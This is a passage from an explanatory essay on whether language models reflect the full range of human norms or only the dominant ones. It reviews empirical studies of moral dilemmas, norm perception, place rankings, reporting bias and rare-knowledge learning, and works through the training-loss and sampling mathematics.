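If 55 percent of commenters found an action acceptable and a model found it acceptable in 95 percent of its answers, Δ would be 0.40. The average Δ was about 0.25 for the GPT models and as high as 0.34 for others. Pooling the answers of all the models lowered the average to 0.22.

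The models came close to people when more than nine in ten commenters agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap between the GPT models and people rose to about 0.34. A model that always gave the same verdict would be off by nearly 0.5 on these dilemmas, so the models mostly gave the same verdict even though people were split. That verdict was usually "acceptable", which is also the more common one on the forum.

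The reasons showed a similar pattern. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models appealed to into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but those ten made up 82 percent of the models' mentions and only 35 percent of the people's. Autonomy accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions, against 5.5 percent of the people's. The models hardly used many of the community's less common reasons.

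Giving the models an age and a gender to answer as did not help, but a method the researchers call Dynamic Moral Profiling did. For each topic, the researchers estimated how often commenters appealed to each of the 60 values. Before every query, they drew a few values at random from this distribution, weighted each one, and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The share of the ten most common values fell from 82 to 51 percent.

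The researchers also drew profiles in the same way from the broad categories of moral foundations theory, and these brought no improvement. This suggests that the particular values matter, since if the method worked just by adding randomness, any source of variety should bring a model's verdicts closer to an even split. The models could therefore reach the minority verdict when given a reason that leads to it, which supports the view that they can express more perspectives than they give by default. The majority view also predicts this result, since it concerns what the models say by default. Because the researchers took the distribution of values from the commenters themselves, the method can reproduce a disagreement that someone has already measured but can't reveal an unmeasured one.

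These results are the best evidence for the majority view, but they come from one English-language forum and from models released by early 2025. They also don't show whether the narrowness comes from pretraining, as the argument requires, or from post-training.

### Whose sense of what is normal

A model can match a community's consensus and still be closer to some of its members than to others. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, compared 11 models with 100 people living in the United States on 400 rules of thumb about everyday conduct. The people estimated how many others would agree with a rule, choosing from five options that ran from less than 1 percent to more than 90 percent. The task therefore tests a sense of the prevailing norm rather than personal agreement, and people can get that norm wrong, as the landlords who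 misjudged one another did.

The researchers numbered the options from 0 to 4 and measured the distance between each model's choice and a group's most common choice. If the group's most common choice was "50 percent" and a model chose "more than 90 percent", the distance was 2. They then looked for the age group, income group and so on with the smallest average distance from each model.

All 11 models were closest to people under 40, people who had never married and people without children. Nine were closest to people with a bachelor's degree. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, and the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning under $30,000. The models split almost evenly between those closest to men and those closest to women. These results are roughly what one would expect if young, educated people wrote much of the corpus. However, the sample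 had only 100 people, so each group is small.

Galarnyk and colleagues also measured how much the models agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.16, depending on the prompt, and the people scored −0.03. The researchers take the models' higher agreement as a sign that models may leave out minority perceptions. But even 0.16 is very low, so it is weak evidence that the 11 models were repeating a single majority opinion.

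### Twenty million comparisons of places

In the largest of the recent tests, Kerche and colleagues at the universities of Oxford and Kentucky asked GPT-4o-mini, which Vicario and colleagues also tested, to compare places. Between March and May 2025 they sent it 20.3 million questions in English, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and instructed it to reply with only the name of one place. The questions covered 311 kinds of comparison, from safety and business to bread, beauty and "vibes". The places included 197 countries and, within a few countries, states, cities and city neighbourhoods.

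They asked about every pair of countries twice, with the order reversed, because in early trials the model always chose the country listed first for some questions. A country gained a point if the model picked it both times and lost one if the model rejected it both times. If the answer changed with the order, neither country scored. They then ranked the countries on each question by total points.

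When asked where people are smarter, the model placed every high-income country in the top group and most African countries in the lowest. When asked where people are more beautiful, it favoured whiter and richer neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. Kerche and colleagues argue that the model had no evidence about intelligence and that its answers reflected how often phrases such as "smart Finns" appeared in its training text.

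That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o-mini's training data, so they could not compare the rankings with counts of phrases in the data, and they describe their reading as interpretive. Without that data, the audit also doesn't establish the claim in the title of the University of Oxford's accompanying announcement, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, because showing that a model amplifies a bias requires knowing how large the bias was in the data.

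The test can also make a small preference look large, because the researchers set the temperature low. At their setting of 0.1, a model that leaned towards Germany by 55 to 45 would name Germany in about 88 percent of its answers. The rankings are therefore poor evidence of how strongly the model leans, though they are good evidence of which way.

The model also did not always put rich Western countries first. It ranked Iran highest for its poetry and Costa Rica for its vibes, and it placed Brazil and Nigeria high for music. These results fit the premise about frequency if the most common thing people write about Iranian culture in English is that it produced great poets. They fit less well with the idea that one dominant group's preferences decide every answer. An English-speaking majority's writing about Iran includes praise, which the model has also learned.

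### Most texts or most people

Critics of the majority view object to the word "majority" because the people whose norms dominate a corpus are often a small part of humankind. About 5 percent of the world's people speak English as their first language. Including second-language speakers, the total is about 1.35 billion, or roughly a sixth of the population, based on figures from Johnson and colleagues. Mandarin has more than twice as many native speakers as English, but Chinese was not among the top five languages in GPT-3's data, which had more than 900 times as many words in English as in Chinese.

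The word "majority" can be misleading even within the United States. In a 2019 survey that Johnson cites, 47 percent of Americans thought protecting the right to own guns was more important than controlling gun ownership, including 81 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats. GPT-3's warning about confiscation therefore reflected one side of an American dispute. It may have been the side that writes more about guns, or the side that writes more petitions, since a demand that readers contact their representatives is typical of petitions.

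Defenders of the view can reply that they meant the majority of texts. This saves the argument, whose premises mention only frequencies in the corpus, but it removes a justification that the word "majority" seems to offer. If most people held a norm, that might be a reason for a chatbot to use it by default, but it is not obviously a reason that the norm appears in most of the text a company could collect. Johnson and colleagues call the process a "digital stochastic version of direct democracy", but it counts documents as votes and leaves open what decides who gets to write them.

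The reply also makes the view harder to test. Showing that a model follows the most frequent norm in its corpus requires counting the norms there, but most researchers infer the frequencies from the model's answers. Kerche and colleagues say that Iran came first for poetry partly because there was little other text about its culture to dilute the fame of Rumi and Hafez, and that Western Sahara came last for musicians because there was little text about its music. Both explanations may be right, but we can't predict from scarcity alone which country will rank high and which will rank low. Researchers who work with open corpora can count norms directly, though Farid and colleagues, who traced OLMo-2's wording to its training data, did not count how often each moral position occurred there.

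At least one result doesn't fit a uniformly Western default. Johnson built a test from World Values Survey questions during an internship at Google. When asked whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, the model gave answers closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands. This is only one question, but we would not expect this result if training on English-language text simply gave a model Western values.

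### Whether survey-style tests measure anything stable

Much of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. Small changes to such questions can change the results a great deal, so testing only one format can mislead. Galarnyk and colleagues presented the answer options in three ways: as a plain list, as a list with descriptions, and as a table with descriptions. On rules drawn from a forum for confessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average distance from people's answers was 1.73 with the plain list and 0.61 with the table. The smallest Llama model was the second closest of the 11 models to people's answers with the plain list, at 0.77, but by far the furthest with the list with descriptions, at 2.56.

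Wording also affects the answers. Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google model, about family in nearly equivalent terms ("important", "not important", "unimportant") and got different answers. When a person does this, we suspect that they misread the question or have no firm opinion. A model that does it may have no opinion for the survey to find. Kovač and colleagues argued this because unrelated conversations about chess and jazz affected models' answers.

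Forcing a choice raises a different problem. Russo and colleagues object that multiple-choice formats leave out the open-ended and context-sensitive part of moral reasoning. One of them, Paul Röttger, had earlier co-written *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), whose title raises the question of whether such tests find a direction at all. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT through its ordinary website which country is the best in the world, it gave a long reply with several criteria and a number of countries. It picked a winner only when told to name one place and write nothing else. Users don't normally give that instruction, so the ranking is not quite the default answer that the majority view is about. But the countries in the long reply were all rich and mostly Western, so the preference was still present, though less obvious, when the question was asked more naturally.

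Researchers have responded to the instability mainly by asking more often. Johnson asked each survey question in many wordings, averaged the results, and corrected for the model's tendency to favour certain answer words whatever the question. She found the averages more reliable than answers to single prompts. Kerche and colleagues got the same answer 97 percent of the time when they repeated a question exactly, and they reversed the order of every pair of countries to remove the effect of position. Even so, the model sometimes chose country A over B and B over C but not A over C, so a single ranking of countries depends partly on the scoring rule.

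Averaging reduces random variation, but random variation is a poor explanation for the lean that these studies report. If the answers were noise, 11 models would not all have come out closest to people who are young, unmarried and childless. But a fault that all the models share, such as a tendency to pick a particular position in the list, could produce a consistent lean. Tests that require the model to explain its answers are therefore a useful check. Russo and colleagues still required a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, but they found the same narrowness in the models' free-form reasons.

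Johnson goes further, arguing from the instability that each prompt helps to create its own answer. If so, there is no single default answer, because even a question that names no group has a language, format and tone that help shape the response. A weaker version of the majority view is still possible, in which most of the prompts people actually write lead to answers near the dominant norms of the corpus. To test this, researchers would need a representative sample of users' real questions, including those from people outside the groups that wrote most of the text.

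## The view that writing is a poor sample of what people do

A third group objects that the corpus is a bad record of human practice, whether a model learns every practice in it or repeats only the most frequent one. People never wrote down much of what they did, and much of what they wrote has not survived. If so, a model can't reflect every practice, because many left no text. It also can't be relied on to reflect the majority's practice, because the most common behaviour in writing may be rare in life.

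The historian Ada Palmer and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue in *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* (2026) that language models learn from writing and from the scripted speech of film and television, but have very little access to unscripted conversation, which is most of the language people produce. Scripts are a poor substitute, since police dramas alone fill a quarter of prime-time television. A model may also learn that people are more quarrelsome than they are, because someone who rages at a friend online leaves a permanent record, while the phone call in which they make up leaves none.

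Palmer and Schneier give historical examples of partial records misleading human readers, but they do not measure whether models make the same mistakes. They grant that chatbots don't imitate online aggression, but maintain that it still shapes the replies, even in how rigidly the chatbots avoid it. That claim seems hard to disprove, since rude and polite replies both fit it.

Their examples involve several kinds of loss. Before a developer can choose or remove a text about a practice, someone must be able to write about the practice and think it worth writing about, the text must survive, and someone must digitise it. More data can correct some of these losses but not others.

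### Who could write

For most of history most people could not write, and many societies had no writing at all. The medieval texts on usury come from theologians, lawyers and merchants. A peasant who borrowed seed grain in spring and repaid it with a little extra at harvest left no account of whether he thought the extra was unjust. Palmer and Schneier cite the Norse sagas, whose poets rarely described the farmers who made up most of the population, so later readers imagined a society of Viking warriors.

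More text from the same writers doesn't help, because more sermons, for example, would leave out the same things. Text of a different kind can help a little. Clerks of medieval church courts took down testimony from people who could not write, although the court chose the questions. Missionaries and anthropologists wrote down oral traditions, but as outsiders, so a model that learns from their texts gets an outsider's picture, like the one Wang and colleagues found when models answered on behalf of blind people. Pock and colleagues concede this gap in their own account.

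Recordings could fill part of the gap for living people. Palmer and Schneier mention a startup that offers to pay people to record their phone calls, but they expect large-scale recording to cause serious privacy problems. People may also talk differently when they know they are being recorded.

### What people thought worth writing down

People who can write still leave most of what they do out of their writing. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The phrase "was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".

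For crashes, they could compare the text with official figures.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions of such crashes in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column divides mentions by crashes. The web text also covers other years and countries, so each ratio means little on its own, but the differences between the ratios are very large.

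Gordon and Van Durme give two causes. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. Listeners already know that people breathe, so speakers have little reason to mention it. The second is that writers prefer what will interest their readers. They mention ordinary things that people care about, so a report on a forest fire lists the homes destroyed but not the chipmunks killed. Famous people also get written about more than others. Cyc, a large hand-built database of general knowledge, once yielded the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it contained from that period were.

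The same bias can affect norms. One norm is that the treasurer of a small club doesn't steal its money. Suppose a country has 100,000 club treasurers, and 100 of them steal in a given year. Newspapers print three stories about each theft and one story for every thousand or so honest treasurers, usually when one retires after decades of service. That makes 300 stories about thieves and roughly 100 about honest treasurers, so about three in four stories are about thieves, although only one treasurer in a thousand steals. Hardly any of the stories state the rule, because every reader knows it.

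A model that learned only from these frequencies would get the descriptive norm backwards and predict that treasurers steal. It would do better on the injunctive norm, because the stories describe the theft as a betrayal of the members and report that the treasurer pleaded guilty and apologised. Adding ten times as many newspapers would not correct the error, because they would contain 3,000 stories about thieves and 1,000 about honest treasurers, which is the same proportion.

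Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested whether scale helps models that learn from captioned images. People who caption a photograph seldom say where the objects are relative to one another, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened just before. Only about 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a web collection with billions of them, described a spatial relation visible in the image. The researchers compared 32 versions of one kind of model, which differed in size and amount of training data. Increasing either one did not improve performance on spatial relations or on what came before and after. Scale did improve counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered scores on three of the four skills.

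Asking people for the missing information worked much better. The researchers had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With standard instructions, 2 captions mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Captions written by a language model had similar gaps, so using them did not solve the problem.

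This evidence concerns captions and applies to norms only by analogy. Several commercial models with undisclosed training data also scored above 90 percent on the spatial test. The result is therefore best read as a reason not to collect more of the same text, since a different kind of text can supply what is missing. In the example of the club treasurers, the equivalent of better instructions would be a survey, which would record the honest ones that newspapers don't mention.

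### What survived

According to Palmer and Schneier, Cicero wrote 10 percent of all surviving Latin, and his work contains 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". (They presumably mean ancient Latin, because medieval and later scholars wrote far more.) By these figures, he used the word at about 21 times the rate of the other surviving authors combined. Because most of the uses come from one politician whose career depended on the republic, a word count could exaggerate how much Romans in general cared about it.

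Lost texts are rarely recovered. A developer could give Cicero less weight in training, but this would not add a Roman baker's opinion of the republic. Historians get around such gaps partly by using coins, graffiti and excavated houses. A model trained on their books can learn that the sagas leave out farmers, but not necessarily what those farmers did. For many practices, the skewed written record is the only evidence.

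Sometimes the texts that could correct a distorted picture did survive. Palmer and Schneier say that chivalric romances, with their kings and courts, led later readers to overlook the many republics of the Middle Ages. But Florence and Venice left many statutes, council minutes and account books. In this case the distortion came from what the readers read, so more data would help.

### What was digitised

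Those account books can't influence a model until someone scans or transcribes them. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues note in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) that the 2012 edition of the Google Books corpus, one of the largest collections of scanned books, contained just over 6 percent of all books ever published. That figure doesn't include handwritten letters, court rolls or ledgers, although a ledger is often the best evidence of what a lender charged.

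This is the filter that more data can correct most directly, because the texts still exist and the main obstacles are cost, access and the difficulty of reading old handwriting. But a complete scan of the Florentine archives would still contain a great deal about people who lent money under contract and very little about neighbours who lent it informally.

### Learning a norm from its breaches

People who think text is a good enough source reply that a model can do more than count how often things are mentioned. Gordon and Van Durme themselves point out that sentences reveal what their writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break. Similarly, a newspaper's decision to report on a dishonest treasurer is evidence that most treasurers are honest. A remark that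 nobody had thought to check the accounts shows how much members normally trust their treasurers.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this idea directly. They had models choose the likelier of two outcomes of an event, such as a girl finding a bug in her cereal and either losing her appetite or pouring milk into the bowl. They then let the models also use sentences about thwarted expectations, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", which makes sense only if people usually would lose it. This made four of the five models perform worse. The models often failed to account for the word "not". For example, they treated as plausible a sentence saying that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water.

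The same study checked three models' estimates of how often people do various things against real frequencies. All three were less accurate than simple counts from the corpus, largely because they overestimated how often rare events happen. BERT, a Google model trained partly on Wikipedia, overestimated how often people die, perhaps because so many Wikipedia articles are about dead people.

Those models were tiny by current standards, and later work on colour suggests that size matters. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, because writers have little reason to say that a banana is yellow. Liu and colleagues looked at 198 objects that each have one typical colour. Choosing the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer for 44 percent of them, and the small models that Paik and colleagues (2021) tested in *The World of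 an Octopus* did no better. The largest version of GPT-3, given five worked examples, got 82 percent right, and its answers matched people's judgments more closely than they matched the Google Books counts.

This is evidence against Gordon and Van Durme's worry that reporting bias might limit what anyone can learn from text, but it doesn't show how the models learned the colour. They may have inferred it from indirect clues or found it stated outright in longer passages, which counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss. People who depend on what others say also miss what others leave out. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours reflected how little sighted people's talk conveys about those colours.

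### Tests on unwritten norms

Two recent studies test norms directly, and they support different conclusions. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. People rarely write down rules for most of these. The researchers had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviours were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each scenario, and then asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating.

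The model's predictions accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages, and they were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96 percent of the participants. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the models predicted the average while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that a judgment of what is appropriate is largely an estimate of a shared standard. Even without the comparison, the 89 percent is strong evidence that a model can learn unwritten norms from text.

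The models also made similar mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but people rated it 6.4. Worshippers read hymns and prayers every week and have little reason to write about it, so reporting bias is a plausible cause, although the study did not test this.

The results were much worse when Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, extended the method to 90 societies. They used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people, and asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict the average for each society. For each scenario they calculated

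compression = (spread of the model's estimates across societies) / (spread of the survey averages across societies)

A value of 1 would mean that a model's estimates differed between societies as much as the survey averages did. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so their estimates showed less than half the difference found in the survey. The estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter. Their correlation with the survey averages was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

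Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary things such as talking and reading a newspaper. They were more accurate when more survey respondents named vulgarity as the likely objection to a behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss differences over vulgarity more explicitly in writing. Reporting bias would lead us to expect this, since a travel guide may warn visitors about kissing in public but is unlikely to explain where one can read a newspaper. They call the explanation provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

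Other explanations are possible. The prompts may not have brought out everything the models had learned about these societies, and prompting in local languages improved the results modestly. However, with prompts in either English or Arabic, none of the models recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The survey also did not use representative samples, and about 70 percent of respondents were students, but limiting the comparison to students made almost no difference.

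Both studies tested judgements of how appropriate a behaviour is, which are closer to the injunctive norm. Reports of breaches should convey that norm fairly well, as in the treasurer example. The tests may therefore understate how much reporting bias distorts a model's picture of what people do.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming any society. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. In the comparison with the survey, however, American respondents ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The default ratings resembled the models' ratings for the United States more than the norms that Americans reported, so they give weaker support to the majority view than the first comparison alone suggests.

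## How prediction training treats common and rare conventions

If texts about a practice make up only a small part of the corpus, pretraining should in theory preserve the practice in proportion to its share of the text. Real models often fall short of this and may miss the practice altogether, although researchers have measured the shortfall mostly with facts, such as people's birthplaces, and rarely with norms.

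### What the training objective rewards

Training programs score a model's predictions with a measure called cross-entropy. For each token in the corpus, the program takes the probability that the model gave to that token and records its negative logarithm as the loss. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6, in units called nats. Training tries to make the average loss as small as possible:

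L(q) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y | x) ln q(y | x)

Here x is a context, y is a possible continuation, p is the frequency in the corpus, and q is the model's probability. The first sum runs over contexts and the second over continuations.

Imagine all the texts in a corpus that take a position on whether a lender may charge interest. In 90 percent of them, interest is an ordinary part of a loan. Another 9 percent follow Deuteronomy and allow it only on loans to foreigners, and the remaining 1 percent ban it altogether, as Aquinas did. (These percentages are invented.) If nothing in the context shows which kind of text the model is predicting, training rewards it most for giving the three positions probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

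Giving the most common position more probability than the ideal model does would increase the average loss. A model that gave 0.98 to ordinary interest and 0.01 to each of the other positions would have an average loss of 0.48 nats, compared with 0.36 for the ideal model. Its loss would be slightly lower on each text that accepts interest but much higher on each text that follows Deuteronomy. A model that gave the ban zero probability would have an infinite loss on any text that bans interest.

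The same holds for any set of frequencies, because the average loss in a given context is the sum of two parts:

loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. A model therefore has the lowest possible loss when it reproduces the corpus frequencies in every context. Such a model would assign the ban a probability of 1 percent after an uninformative opening and 100 percent after an opening found only in texts that ban interest.

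So cross-entropy by itself gives no reason to expect a model to exaggerate the majority norm. But it trains the model to match the frequencies of texts, so it provides no training signal for a practice that left no texts.

### Choosing words from the probabilities

A model that has learned the right proportions can still give lopsided answers, because the program that picks the words may not follow the probabilities as they stand. A temperature T changes them as follows:

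q_T(y) = q(y)^(1/T) / Σ q(y′)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001. Among 10,000 answers, the ban would appear about once instead of 100 times. Some programs always take the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding, and in this example they would always produce ordinary interest. A temperature above 1 makes rare answers more likely. At 1.5 the ban would get about 4 percent, four times its share of the texts.

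Sampling at a low temperature favours the likeliest answer, which could lead a model to reflect only the majority's practice. However, the context can change which answer is likeliest.

### Working out where a prompt comes from

Suppose a prompt contains a phrase that is 50 times as likely to appear in texts that ban interest as in other texts. Before the phrase, the odds that the text bans interest were 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 50, which gives 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34 percent. A phrase 1,000 times as likely in those texts would raise the probability to about 91 percent. Weaker cues can also combine, so two independent phrases, each 50 times as likely in those texts, would raise it to about 96 percent.

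The table shows what an ideal model would do with such cues at two temperatures.

| Cue in the prompt | Temperature | Ordinary interest | Foreigners only | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 50 times likelier under the ban | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 50 times likelier under the ban | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 times likelier under the ban | 1 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.91 |
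| 1,000 times likelier under the ban | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

With the weaker cue, lowering the temperature still makes the ban less likely, but with the stronger cue it makes the ban more likely. Cues also tended to matter more than temperature in the book reviews that Majer and colleagues studied. When they raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5, a Gemini 2.5 model covered 77 percent of the human reviewers' points, up from 72 percent. When they gave the model a different persona for each review, it covered 98 percent. In the smallest model they tested, though, the higher temperature helped more than the personas did.

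A prompt can also identify its source through examples. If someone gives GPT-3 the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", its likeliest next word is "Polish". Nobody trained it specifically to complete lists of this kind. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain it as a by-product of predicting long documents. To predict the end of a biography well, a model has to work out from the beginning that it is a biography. They call whatever shapes a whole document its concept, and write the model's prediction as an average over all the concepts it might be facing:

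p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each example in the prompt changes the weights in this average. Suppose the prompt lists rulings on particular loans, and a writer who bans interest is five times as likely as other writers to give each ruling. The probability that the writer bans interest would rise from 1 percent to 20 percent after two rulings, 56 percent after three and 86 percent after four.

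Xie and colleagues prove that a predictor given enough examples will infer the right concept, provided that the examples distinguish it from the alternatives. The evidence in each example has to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's format, which is odd because ordinary documents rarely jump from one person's nationality to another's. Ten rulings that borrowers must repay what they owe would not help the predictor identify the convention, because all three conventions lead to that ruling. The concept must also be among those that generated the training documents, so this kind of inference can't select a convention that the corpus doesn't contain.

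The proof assumes that the model fits the corpus exactly, and the accompanying experiments used small artificial datasets. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a similar Bayesian account of large models in practical settings. But even if real models infer the source of a prompt, they can only use the cues they have learned.

### Why rare conventions are easy to miss

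If every text banning interest opened with the same unmistakable phrase, a model that used the phrase would predict the ban with certainty. A model that ignored it would give the ban a probability of 0.01, which would raise its loss by 4.6 nats on each of those texts. Only one in a hundred texts on interest contains the ban, so the average increase over all of them would be just 0.046 nats. Ignoring an equally clear sign of Deuteronomy's rule would add 2.4 nats each time but 0.22 nats on average, nearly five times as much.

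Texts about interest are also a tiny part of any general corpus. If one prediction in a million concerned this question, learning to recognise the ban would lower the average loss by less than a ten-millionth of a nat. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this average, and slightly better guesses about commas could easily reduce it more.

An ideal model would learn both, but real training can fall short in several ways. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out that too few observations, too restricted a model and too little training can all produce similar learning curves. The remedies differ, however. More medieval texts would help if the model had seen the opening phrase only a few times, but they would help less if the model was too small to have any capacity left for it.

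*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) estimates when a model learns each token during training and finds that it learns rare tokens substantially later than common ones. But a rare convention can be expressed in common tokens. For example, "It is a sin to charge for a loan" consists entirely of common words, and the model has to learn when to put them together.

### Rare facts

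*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of what models learn from rare material. For each of thousands of trivia questions, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

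Rare questions might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues tested how well people answered them when given the relevant background text. People did best on the rarest questions. The researchers also removed the matching documents for a sample of questions from a corpus and retrained a smaller model on what remained. The new model did much worse than the old one on questions that had originally had many matching documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference. The document counts were rough, though. The researchers checked 300 of the matched documents by hand, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

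The researchers doubted that collecting more web text would help much. The same facts tended to be common or rare in five large corpora collected in different ways, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better on questions about rare facts, but the improvement was so gradual that the researchers estimated a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. That estimate extrapolates from one family of models from 2022, so it is a poor forecast for models trained differently. Searching for a relevant document and putting it in the prompt was more promising, because the model didn't have to rely on what it had learned in training.

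Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that scaling has improved average performance but failures persist on rare knowledge, including cultural knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports experiments in which existing models were pretrained further on documents containing updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about a person or place was how often that person or place had appeared in the original pretraining. Some rare facts were never learned by any of the models. In one model trained for 100 passes over the documents, the average prediction error fell and stayed low, but recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. A falling average error therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is learning or retaining any particular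 fact.

### Thresholds

Experiments by Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, suggest that a model may learn almost nothing from material below a certain frequency, rather than learning it slowly but steadily as the results above might imply. The researchers invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed their biographies with ordinary web text. They then trained small models on the mixture and tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

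A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25 percent or less of the training text, and its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. For a model six times larger, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero when biographies were 30 percent of the text to about 80 percent when they were 40 percent. Longer training hardly helped. With the biographies at 20 percent, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each one about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still close to zero.

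Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity resembles someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever offers the most value for its weight. Here the value is the reduction in average loss, and the weight is the capacity used. As long as another bit of capacity lowers the loss more when spent on web text than on a biography, the best strategy is to ignore the biographies. A larger model reaches a point where the remaining patterns in the web text are worth less than the biographies, and then it starts learning them. If f is the lowest frequency at which a model of size M learns a fact, the theory predicts

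f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In the experiments the exponent was 1.15, not far from the 1.28 that the theory predicted. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

The theory also explains why a model can learn more biographies when it is trained on fewer. When the researchers removed half of a set of biographies but kept the total amount of biographical text the same, a model that had learned almost none of them reached 37 percent accuracy on the whole original set, including the removed half. Each remaining biography now appeared twice as often, which put it above the threshold. By analogy, a small model might learn none of forty rare customs from a corpus with a little text about each, but learn all twenty if the corpus covered only twenty, with twice as much text about each.

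If norms behave like this, a model that was too small would not learn the ban on interest at all. No wording of the prompt could bring it out, although a user could still supply it by pasting in a scholastic text. Such a model would not hold every practice in its corpus. But the largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and today's leading models are probably much larger, so their thresholds should be much lower. Gu and colleagues also expect the jump to be less visible in real data, where some things are easier to learn than others and each may have its own threshold. They did find the predicted relation between size and rarity in three families of publicly available models, using the number of views of a Wikipedia article as a rough measure of how often its facts appear online.

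### What crowds out rare text

The knapsack explanation implies that rare facts compete with everything else in the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also used invented biographies to test which kinds of text compete most. A model stored about two bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

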